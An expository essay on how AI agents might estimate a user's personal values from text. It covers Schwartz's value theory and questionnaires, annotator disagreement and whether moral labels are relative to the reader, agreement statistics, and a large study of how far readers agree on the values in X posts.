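# Estimating Personal Values from Text Without a Ground Truth

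## What an agent must find out, and what a text can tell it

Personal AI agents now send emails and buy things for their users. OpenAI opened its version, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, in competition with Meta's Muse (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). An agent with this access will sooner or later face a choice its user never spelled out, such as whether a cheaper supplier is worth a longer contract. To choose as the user would want, it must estimate what the user cares about, and much of its evidence is text.

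Research on estimating personal values from text takes its idea of a value from psychology and most of its methods from computational work on language. Researchers normally train and score a system against a ground truth, a set of labels they treat as correct, but here it is unclear who could supply those labels. People can find a spam filter's mistakes by checking the junk folder, but a wrong guess about whether a person puts security above independence may never be noticed.

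### Values and their order

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person treats as a guide across many situations. Wanting to run one's own affairs at work, at home and in politics is a value, but liking a certain make of car is too narrow to count. This definition goes back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, found that his theory was the most common model of values, with 34 articles using instruments built on it.

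Most people, when asked, will call most values important, but they rank them differently. The term "value priorities" refers to this ranking. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, describe trade-offs in which a value affects what people do by competing with the other values at stake. Knowing that a user values security is therefore nearly useless to an agent unless it also knows what the user would give up for security.

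Schwartz derives his values from three things every human life requires: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping the group alive. He arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both (a night out may bring pleasure and novelty), while values on opposite sides, such as novelty and safety, conflict. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the first and last rows are also neighbours.

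| Broad group | Original ten values and their goals | Narrower values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| On the border | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Undivided |
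| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| On the border | (none) | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint, keeping to norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for inherited customs | Undivided |
| On the border | (none) | Humility: seeing oneself as a small part of things |
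| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close by | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |

Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, because the motives shade into one another and where to divide them is a matter of convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) moved from ten values to nineteen because a broad value can combine two that predict different things. The original theory, for example, counted concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety as one value, security. The paper cites a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

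The circle of values affects how to measure disagreement between people who label text. If one reader marks a passage as hedonism and another marks it as stimulation, they nearly agree, because the two values are neighbouring parts of a continuum. A reader who marks it as security disagrees much more with both. A scoring method that treats every mismatch alike ignores this difference.

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, is narrower. It sorts concerns about right and wrong into five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Researchers who label tweets and news often prefer it, partly because it comes with a ready-made dictionary of moral words. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement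 Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) name both it and Schwartz's theory as answers to which values an AI system should know about. The two lists only partly overlap. The foundations leave out ambition and pleasure, and Schwartz's circle has no obvious place for disgust at impurity, so the choice of theory determines what a reader can find in a text.

### Measuring priorities with a questionnaire

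Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires rather than from text. The standard instrument for the nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each value, and each item describes another person. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one of the items for universalism–nature: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "value" never appears. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people may never have put their values into words but find it easy to compare themselves with someone else.

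The score for each value is the average of its three ratings. Researchers then usually centre the scores, which means subtracting the person's average across all the items. Take three invented scores: 6 for security, 5 for benevolence and 4 for stimulation. Their mean is 5, so the centred scores are +1, 0 and −1. Someone more sparing with high ratings, who gave 4, 3 and 2, ends up with the same centred scores, and on this view the two people have the same priorities. (A real calculation uses all nineteen values.)

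Schwartz centres ratings because people use rating scales differently and because trade-offs between values drive behaviour, so he thinks researchers should measure relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the average rating removed by centring can be meaningful. A person who rates every value low may not be guided much by values. Centring also changes what a result means. In a meta-analysis of 60 studies that they discuss, valuing power correlated with agreeableness at −0.25 on raw ratings and at −0.57 on centred ones, because the centred score measures how much a person values power relative to their other values.

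The relative reading is probably right for an agent that has to choose between options. The objection still has a counterpart in text, because some people explain their motives at length and others hardly at all. A high raw count of "security" passages may therefore reflect a talkative writer, so an estimator needs a similar correction.

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. When they pooled the groups, the nineteen values fell in the predicted order around the circle with no reversals. For fifteen of the values, the three items were also acceptably consistent with one another in at least 41 of the groups. Humility did worst, with acceptable consistency in only four. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the questionnaire measures all nineteen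 values consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants. The questionnaire therefore measures most values decently and a few poorly, so it is a less reliable check on text-based estimates of those few.

People in the 49 groups also had quite similar priorities. After centring, the typical group mean was 0.79 for benevolence–caring and −1.40 for power–dominance. An estimator that ignored the text and gave everyone the average ordering of values would therefore look fairly accurate.

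### Three steps, and a dispute about the list

A questionnaire takes a few minutes and produces answers about life in general. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue that such answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not reflect what people do. They prefer to work from behaviour, which they define as people's actions and the reasons they give for them. Actions alone are not enough, because the same purchase can serve several values. They call the whole process value inference and divide it into three steps.

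An agent must first identify which values matter in the setting, then estimate how each person orders them. If it serves several people, such as a household, it must also aggregate their orders into one for the group. Defensible rules for aggregation include a utilitarian one, which picks the order closest to the majority's, and an egalitarian one, which picks the order that minimizes the distance to the person whose own order is furthest from it.

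The steps depend on one another, which Liscio and colleagues illustrate with an imagined citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. Her estimated values differ greatly from the group's. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the system may have misread her comments, or her estimate may be right and the group's ranking wrong. Her agent cannot determine which explanation is correct using the data it already has, so it asks her why she voted for a particular proposal. Liscio and colleagues conclude that inferring values from recorded behaviour alone is unlikely to work well, because people's priorities are often implicit even to themselves and take shape when someone asks a concrete question.

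Researchers disagree most about the list of values that identification should produce. Schwartz's list is general by design. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues argue for values that are defined and apply within one context. For example, privacy matters in social media, but physical health mostly does not. They suggest that people making a decision about green energy will find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that policy makers will learn more from the answer.

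Axies is a method for producing such lists. Software repeatedly selects an opinion unlike those already shown from a large collection, so that a few annotators (people who read texts and label them) see the full range of views without reading everything. Each annotator writes down values and keywords, and the group then merges its lists. Six annotators in two groups of three did this for COVID-19 measures and for energy policy, using comments from public consultations. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers compared the results with Schwartz's list. The new lists were more specific to their contexts and better suited to labelling opinions, and the two groups of annotators produced consistent lists.

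That is good evidence about labelling, but it does not show whether a context-specific list predicts a person's choices better, and the paper offers its claim about energy decisions as a conjecture. There is also a counterargument in Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), which accepts that people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about work or family. On that view, context changes the order of the values but not which values are on the list.

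Both positions have merit for a personal agent. It may handle an electricity contract and a quarrel with a cousin on the same day, and with a separate list of values for every context, it would have nothing to carry from one to the next. But a general value like "self-direction" gives little guidance on choosing an electricity tariff. A general list that applies across contexts, with specific values under it for each decision, seems like a sensible compromise, though someone then has to work out how the two levels connect.

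### One message, four targets

Suppose an invented homeowner, Marta, writes this to a friend:

> We finally got the solar panels. My daughter says it's our duty to the planet, and she's right, of course. Mostly I was sick of the power company putting its prices up whenever it felt like it.

Marta's agent has access to the message and must renew the household's electricity contract. Someone might want to infer four things here: the value a reader sees in the text, the value Marta meant to convey, her standing priorities, and the action that would serve those priorities. It is easy to measure one of these and report it as another.

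Annotators can choose different values for the same text without misreading it. One sees "duty to the planet" and marks universalism–nature. Another notices that Marta resents being at the company's mercy and marks self-direction–action. A third, thinking mainly of the bills, might choose personal security. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that a single behaviour may reflect several values at once. The wording of a text makes some of them easier to find than others. Marta names the planet but leaves the reader to infer independence, so a program that counts keywords would find the first and miss the second. A context-specific list would have included "energy independence" as an option, and more annotators might have picked it.

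A value expression is defined as what a reader takes a text to convey, so nothing outside the readers can be used to check their labels. Each label accurately records one reader's interpretation. Researchers can measure how much readers agree, and often they do not agree much. But recruiting more readers only adds more interpretations, and even a unanimous panel could have been misled by the same striking phrase.

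What Marta meant is a separate matter. She may only have been grumbling about the company. "She's right, of course" could express conviction, politeness towards her daughter, or a joke that the friend will get but an annotator with only three sentences to go on will miss. The duty to the planet is the daughter's phrase, and people don't necessarily hold the values they quote. If Marta had posted the news to a local climate group, she might have led with the planet and left out the prices, though her reasons for buying the panels would have been the same. A reader of that post couldn't tell how much of the value she expressed was performance.

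In this case, someone can check the estimate by asking Marta, preferably soon. Her answer deserves more weight than an annotator's guess, but it isn't decisive, because much of people's thinking about values stays implicit.

Marta's standing priorities are even harder to infer from her message. It is about buying solar panels, so it mentions values relevant to that purchase, which may not be the ones most important to her. She does rank two motives by writing "mostly", which is more than most messages offer, but she ranks them only for this purchase. That is little evidence of how she would trade independence against nature when choosing a job or voting.

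A person may also care about a value that her text doesn't mention. Marta writes nothing about looking after the people close to her, because the panels didn't put that at stake. Yet this value ranks near the top in most of the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, and it quite likely ranks near the top for her. An estimator that gave zero to every value a text leaves out would rank her family's welfare equal to dominating other people, which she also doesn't mention. More text reduces the problem only if it comes from different parts of her life. Two hundred emails to the power company would mostly make the agent's estimate of her feelings about the company more precise.

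This target has the best outside check. Marta can fill in the PVQ-RR, and a researcher can compare her answers with what the system inferred. As already described, the questionnaire measures some values badly and doesn't specify a context, but her answers come from outside the text and from the person the estimate is about. They can't show whether readers labeled her message correctly, though. If Marta's answers put nature low, that doesn't make the annotator who marked universalism–nature wrong about the message. A system can also agree with every reader of the message and still get Marta's priorities backwards.

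An agent that knows a person's priorities correctly still can't choose a contract from them alone. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that the phrase "a person's values" covers: the weight someone gives each value, and how well they think each option serves it. In the paper's example, four friends decide whether to travel by private car or by car sharing. One of them gives power a weight of 0.2, tradition 0.2 and safety 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 7, he rates the private car at 6 for power, 3 for tradition and 3 for safety, and car sharing at 2, 5 and 5. He rates the private car low for safety because he thinks he drives badly.

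To turn this into a choice, multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results. This is the linear rule that Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also use to represent a person's value system:

- Private car: 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6
- Car sharing: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4

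Car sharing scores higher. Now suppose he thought he was a good driver and swapped the two safety ratings. The private car would score 4.8 and car sharing 3.2, so the right action would change even though his priorities had not. An agent that had learned his weights perfectly but assumed that everyone judges safety alike would book the wrong trip.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues call this part of the job value learning, and remark that Liscio and colleagues' account of value inference omits it. Their own method assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what serves which value and differ mainly in how much weight they give each value. That may hold in medicine, their example, but it seems less likely to hold in a household, where judging what serves a value depends on things like how well someone thinks they drive.

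For Marta these losses add up. An agent that accepted the "planet" reading might sign her up for a certified green tariff with the company she was complaining about. An agent that correctly worked out how much she wants to run her own affairs would still have to know whether she thinks a home battery makes her independent or ties her to a different firm's maintenance plan. Marta can cancel, which provides a partial check, and her later choices are also evidence about her priorities. But she might keep the contract because it suits her or because she never looked at it.

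### The statistics

Research on these questions relies on a few statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond chance. It subtracts the share of texts on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label, from the share on which they do agree, then divides the result by one minus the share expected by luck. Two readers who agree on 90% of texts, where luck alone would give 80%, have a kappa of 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for any number of readers, allows missing labels, and can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a contradiction. For both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether answers to a questionnaire's items are consistent with one another, is a different statistic. Rank correlation compares two orderings, such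 as a system's estimate of Marta's priorities and her own answers, and runs from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. F1 scores a system that marks values as present or absent. It combines precision, the share of the system's "present" marks that match the reference labels, with recall, the share of the reference's "present" marks that the system found, in an average that stays low if either one is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the system's success rates on texts where the reference has the value and on texts where it does not. F1 and balanced accuracy both give low scores to a system that always answers "absent" for a rare value. If a value appears in 5 texts out of 100, such a system is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, and its F1 for that value is zero.

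## The argument that moral labels are relative to the interpreter

All of these statistics compare labels with other labels. If the reference labels come from three students who happen to read alike, a system with a perfect F1 has learned to read like those three students. Several researchers think that values allow nothing better, because a label is only ever right for some reader. In steps, the argument is:

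1. A value label reports what someone takes a text to convey.
2. Readers who are well informed and share the definitions of the values still sometimes label the same text differently.
3. Nothing independent of readers' judgments selects one of these readings as the right one.
4. So a label is correct only relative to a reader.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from ValueEval'23, a dataset in which crowd workers marked the values behind arguments. One argument is for a multi-party political system, on the grounds that it would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked this argument to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues give a plausible reason for each choice. More parties might give everyone equal opportunities, which is a universalist concern,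 or they might solve problems better than one party could and so make citizens safer.

Universalism lies across Schwartz's circle from achievement and isn't next to security, so even a scoring method that forgives near misses would count these labels as a disagreement. The sentence mentions ideas but not equality, success or safety, so it doesn't settle which label is right. Schwartz defines universalism, but his definition doesn't settle whether praise for fresh ideas expresses it. A third annotator could agree with one of the first two, or could focus on the word "ideas" and choose self-direction–thought. According to this argument, "universalism" correctly reports one person's reading, "achievement and personal security" correctly reports another's, and there is no further fact about which values the sentence expresses.

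The argument has to rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the sentence may express all three values and each annotator noticed only some of them. The dataset's list has 54 values and annotators could mark several, so it would be easy to overlook one. To test this, a researcher could show the first annotator the second one's labels. If she agrees that they apply too, the two never disagreed about the text, and the best label combines theirs. If she considers achievement and rejects it, the two interpret the sentence differently. We can't distinguish these cases from a dataset that stores only the boxes annotators ticked, so some of the apparent support for the argument is probably oversight.

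The conclusion also allows for simple mistakes. An annotator who ticks the wrong box or misses the word "not" produces a label that is wrong by her own standards, and she would change it on rereading.

### Three meanings of "relative"

People who call value labels subjective may mean that each text has a correct label that readers perceive imperfectly. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* leans this way. It grants that the labels are subjective, but counts both disagreement and error as noise that makes a classifier worse at recognizing moral foundations. People may instead mean that the label depends on the reader's concepts and background, as the argument concludes. Or they may mean that there are no objective values, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, describe his position,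 error theory, as the view that all moral claims are false because no objective moral values exist. Moral realists, by contrast, think that moral claims report facts and that some are true regardless of anyone's conventions.

Medicine has good examples of facts that are hard to discern. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. The pathologists' grades don't change the tumour, and the course of the disease may eventually show who was right. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that labels are relative to the interpreter. The argument depends on the premise that nothing outside the readers could settle which label is correct.

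The argument doesn't need Mackie's claim either, because whether values are objective is independent of whether readings of a text are objective. If Mackie is right, it could still be clear which value a text expresses, just as a horoscope can clearly promise romance even though astrology is false. And if the realists are right and protecting nature is objectively good, that wouldn't determine whether Marta's message about her solar panels expresses concern for nature.

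Researchers often conflate the subjectivity of values with the relativity of value labels. Homayounirad and colleagues, citing Mackie, explain disagreement over labels by the subjective nature of valuing. But people can describe subjective things objectively. Taste in food is subjective, yet any competent reader of "I can't stand coriander" will know that the writer dislikes it. If value labels are relative to the interpreter, the reason must be that texts seldom show values as plainly as that sentence shows a dislike.

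LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system's decisions are ethical, because its builders would have to assume both that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose between outcomes of unavoidable car accidents. A self-driving car scored against those choices would get credit for matching average opinion, which may be wrong. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone, and researchers who use the term have to ask whose values they mean.

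This objection doesn't apply to labelling a text, because a label describes what someone conveys without endorsing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, similarly distinguishes normative ethics, which asks what people ought to do and lacks broadly applicable ground truth, from descriptive ethics, which has established datasets and measurement tools. But if labels are relative to readers, part of descriptive ethics also lacks a ground truth.

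In philosophy, appraiser relativism is a similar view about moral judgments themselves. It holds that a moral judgment is true or false relative to the standards of the person who makes it, whereas agent relativism applies the standards of the person whose conduct is being judged. If one person calls a lie wrong and another calls it permissible, an appraiser relativist can accept both judgments. In the argument about labels, the reader corresponds to the appraiser and the text to the lie. This argument makes a much narrower claim than appraiser relativism, and someone can accept it while believing that lying is wrong for everybody.

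A standard objection to appraiser relativism is that it rules out real disagreement. If each person speaks only for their own standards, people who think they are contradicting each other are not. The same follows for labels, and some researchers welcome it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Giving up disagreement seems less serious for labels than in ethics, but annotators do argue about labels and change each other's minds. A relativist has to say that an annotator who changes her label after a discussion has improved her reading by her own standards, and hasn't moved closer to a correct answer that existed independently of them. This seems right for many such changes, but strained for others, such as when a colleague explains a joke she had missed.

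### What annotators are told

The doubt about correct labels also appears in annotators' instructions. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) had 13 undergraduates label 35,108 tweets for the five virtues and five vices of moral foundations theory, with at least three people reading each tweet. Their coding guide warns that it is often hard to tell which foundation a writer has in mind. Suppose a tweet calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". It probably concerns fairness if the writer is a secular liberal worried about women's rights, but it may concern purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. The annotator usually doesn't know who wrote the tweet.

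Annotators can't rely on literal meaning alone, since someone who tweets about wanting to murder a dog because it is so cute isn't expressing harm. Under the guide's compromise, annotators rely mainly on explicit signals and guess at the author's intention only when they can strongly defend the guess.

The guide then states that nobody can determine the true accuracy of a code (its word for a label), because there is no objective criterion to compare it with. The nearest substitute is consensus "among some constituency". Training coders until they rarely disagree "does not change this fact but rather hides it". Hoover and colleagues therefore want training to give coders shared concepts and a few rules of thumb, but to stop short of "fabricating agreement". They told their annotators to be consistent, but not to adopt habits that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment.

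This passage probably comes from a guide to coding moral values that Hoover and three co-authors released in 2017. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeats it with light rewording in the appendix to its collection of 25,671 Chinese posts, so the two corpora don't provide independent support for the claim. But Cao, Hu and colleagues do much of what the passage warns against. Their three annotators discussed the posts they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, and a majority vote fixed the labels. Hoover and colleagues also use majority votes to count labels and train their classifiers, and two votes out of four are enough for a tweet to count as expressing purity.

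The guide's reasoning is weaker than its advice. It argues that nobody can check a label because moral values are inherently subjective, but the coriander example shows why that doesn't follow. The abortion tweet is better evidence, since two informed readers could defend different labels for it indefinitely. Even so, the readers are missing information about the tweet's author, which the author presumably has.

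### Keeping the differences or removing them

Perspectivism means treating differences between annotators as information. In the weak version that Basile and colleagues describe, researchers collect many people's labels, or hold a meeting where everyone can speak, and then reduce the results to one label per text. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Basile and colleagues prefer to place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective rather than divide them sharply. Every judgment depends partly on a shared language and culture and partly on the circumstances in which it is made, even when a machine makes it. Researchers should estimate where their task lies on the spectrum before they decide how much of the variation to keep.

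Their case for keeping annotators' disagreement is partly about fairness. A majority vote presents the majority's opinion as if it were objective and discards the minority's. It is also practical, since a doctor or a judge benefits from knowing that a case is borderline. But researchers must pay more annotators, many standard training methods expect one label per item, and testing is harder without a single reference.

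Basile and colleagues apply perspectivism to medicine as well as to language, which shows that it doesn't depend on labels being relative. A hospital could keep every pathologist's grade because the differences show which slides are hard, and still believe that each tumour has one correct grade. Good results from perspectivist methods would therefore be weak evidence that labels are relative.

Plank comes closer to the relativist's position. A single correct answer makes sense when the question is whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when the question is whether a comment is toxic. Plank separates plausible variation from errors such as lapses of attention, and cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. But Plank lists several causes of such variation, and they don't all fit the relativist's argument equally well. If several labels are correct, the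 text has all of them. If an annotator is unsure, there may be a fact she can't make out. Only genuine disagreement between confident readers fits the argument well, and a dataset that records only labels can't distinguish it from the other causes.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset builders should first decide what they want the labels for. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, which produces a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the builders write one view into the guidelines and ask everyone to apply it. A social media company needs prescriptive labels because it has a policy to enforce. When annotators disagree under prescriptive annotation, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, but under descriptive annotation the disagreement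 may be what the researchers wanted to find.

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better, but they criticize datasets whose builders never chose between them, because such datasets neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently. Much of the moral labelling described above has this problem. For example, Cao and colleagues accept that the judgments are subjective but then discuss them until they agree.

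### Objections and replies

The abortion tweet suggests an objection, which is that the author's intention determines the correct label. Asking the person who wrote the tweet would settle the choice between fairness and purity. This view is the counterpart of agent relativism, since it judges labels by the author's standards. It is correct when researchers want to know what the author meant, because a label can then be false.

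But sometimes the reader's interpretation is what matters. A politician who means to sound caring but comes across as bossy has still conveyed something about authority to the audience. Authors may also have no settled view of what they meant. Marta might say on Monday that her message was about independence and on Friday that it was about money, without lying either time. So the objection restricts the argument to value expressions, as defined earlier, but does not refute it.

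Some disagreements over labels come from a lack of knowledge. Someone who doesn't speak a dialect will misread it, and their label isn't worth adding to the dataset. The argument therefore applies only to informed readers. Yet Hoover and colleagues report that even expert coders, who know the theory and the subject, often disagree about which foundation is relevant, and that it is often unclear who is right.

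*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of students who looked for moral foundations in news articles. Some had an hour of online training, while others took a year-long weekly seminar with homework. The amount of training made little difference to how well coders agreed. Expertise in labelling values is usually judged by agreement with other experts, whereas in medicine patients' outcomes can show which experts deserve trust. An appeal to experts on value labels therefore mostly replaces one group of readers with another.

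The most damaging objection is that researchers specified the task badly. Röttger and colleagues tested something close to this by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition. The table gives the results using Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators.

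| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not reduce disagreement at all. The annotators who had one disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal judgment, so they were probably falling back on their own views. This weakens the argument about values, because annotators who share only brief definitions of each value may be doing the same. Detailed instructions would probably remove much of their disagreement, and the fact that readers who share the definitions still differ is weaker evidence if the definitions are too thin to guide anyone.

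The reply is that the annotators agreed because the guidelines fixed one reading. Someone had to decide what would count as hateful, and if that person had chosen a different definition, the annotators would presumably have agreed just as well on different labels. Similarly, a guideline that "new ideas" always counts as self-direction would settle the label for the multi-party example, but one annotator would still read the sentence as being about equality. The experiment concerned hate speech, and agreement on values may not reach 0.78, but the reply doesn't depend on that figure.

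Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give a philosophical reason to doubt that instructions can ever be complete. Following Wittgenstein, they argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. Their example is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules allowed it, but officials banned it because it was dangerous and made the game dull, though no rule had required the game to be skilful or creative. Anyone who writes guidelines for values will also meet cases they did not foresee. Still, a kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply an incomplete rule in much the same way most of the time, so the incompleteness matters less in practice than in principle.

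Annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each text. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they do. This would take little extra work and would show how much of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Researchers could see whether two annotators applied different guidelines or understood the same one differently. Only the second would give the relativist's argument much support.

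Many labels are undisputed. Röttger and colleagues mention a study across eight countries in which people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. A relativist can accept this, just as passengers on a train can agree that their luggage is at rest even though motion is relative. Readers with similar concepts will give similar labels, and where nearly everyone agrees, a majority vote loses almost nothing. The objection does show that the argument could be true and hardly matter. If readers differed on only one text in a thousand, nobody would need to rebuild a dataset over it. But high agreement in a particular dataset doesn't prove much, since researchers can get it by collecting only clear cases.

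Finally, an agent has to choose a reading before it can act, as when a personal assistant renews Marta's electricity contract. That doesn't make the chosen reading the only correct one. Because the agent works for Marta, it can ask her, and her answer is a better guide than an average of strangers' readings. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, compares the problem to that of a homeowner hiring an estate agent, who acts for the homeowner without having the same information or aims. LaCroix argues that robust alignment between the two requires language, because nothing else transfers information so well. If Marta's agent can't ask her, it can look for an option that does tolerably well on every plausible reading, such as a green tariff she can cancel at any time. Relativity would prevent the agent from acting only if it made all readings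 equally good for every purpose, and the argument doesn't imply that.

### Four predictions

Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and suggest that it may be impossible in some settings. Even so, the view that readers really differ predicts four patterns that we would not expect from random noise.

One prediction of this argument is that disagreement will survive training. Careless annotators should improve with practice, and people who misunderstood a definition should improve once someone explains it. Weber and colleagues found that extra training barely affected agreement, which fits the prediction but could also mean that the articles were too hard for anyone. Training is a fair test if it teaches annotators what the values mean, but training them to give particular answers would remove real differences along with the noise.

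If moral labels are relative to the interpreter, each person's labels should also be stable over time. Suppose instead that each text either does or doesn't express security, and that every reader gets this wrong at random 10% of the time. Two readers will then disagree on 18% of texts, because one is wrong and the other right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1. A reader who labels the texts again a month later will also disagree with her own earlier labels on 18% of them. So if random error explains all the disagreement, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If they contradict themselves much less often, the readers must differ in some lasting way. Testing this requires each person to label the same texts twice, with enough time between sessions to forget their first answers. Stability alone doesn't show that labels are relative to the interpreter, because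 someone who has misunderstood "universalism" will misapply it consistently.

If background shapes reading, facts about a person should also predict the labels they choose. Weber and colleagues found that coders' characteristics predicted how reliable their coding was, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns how much coders agreed, not which foundations they saw. More direct evidence comes from outside the study of values, where Röttger and colleagues cite work showing that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Labels can be predictable in this way and still be mistaken, since few people would call this difference a legitimate alternative reading. It looks more like unfamiliarity with the dialect, or prejudice.

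The argument's most specific prediction is that labels will track the annotator's own values, so people who prize purity will find more of it in what they read. Hoover and colleagues collected the data needed to test this, including each annotator's answers to a questionnaire on the moral foundations, but had not yet fully included them in their analysis. Their annotators were also badly suited to the test, since ten of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side and the group's average score for purity was 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.67 for care. A larger and more varied group could show whether the correlation exists. Interpreting it would be harder, because a reader who cares about purity might be noticing what others miss or projecting her own concerns onto the text, and her labels would look the same either way.

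## How far readers agree on the values in a text

The 13 students who worked for Hoover and colleagues were too few and too alike to show much about how far readers in general agree. In a similar but far larger study, *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 people in the United States label posts from X for Schwartz's nineteen values. The participants were aged 18 to 85, and about as many leaned Republican as Democrat. They agreed only weakly about which values a post expresses.

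The posts came from the feeds of 281 X users, who installed a browser extension that copied 265,442 posts. Epstein and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove posts that most people wouldn't understand and pick out posts likely to express each value, because some values seldom come up. The final 5,211 posts therefore probably express values more clearly than posts in an ordinary feed do. Each participant rated 30 of them, and a typical post had six readers.

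Readers rated how strongly a post reflected each value, from 0 to 6. To save time, they first chose the broad groups of values they thought the post touched on, then rated only the values in those groups. So if two readers disagree about whether a post touches on a group, one can end up with zeros for every value in it while the other has a range of ratings.

Every annotator practised on four invented posts and couldn't continue until they had picked the right answers. They then took a test on four more posts that had clear answers in a pre-study, and the researchers turned away anyone who got fewer than two right. That is a low threshold, but the process meant that all annotators had seen the definitions before they began labelling.

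Epstein and colleagues compared two sets of ratings for a post by ranking the nineteen values according to each set and calculating the rank correlation. The table shows the average correlations across posts.

| A reader's ratings compared with those of | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
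| GPT-4o trained further on averaged ratings | 0.294 |
| A model personalised to the reader | 0.334 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its low score without extra training is weak evidence about current models. The agreement of 0.201 between two people won't go out of date in the same way.

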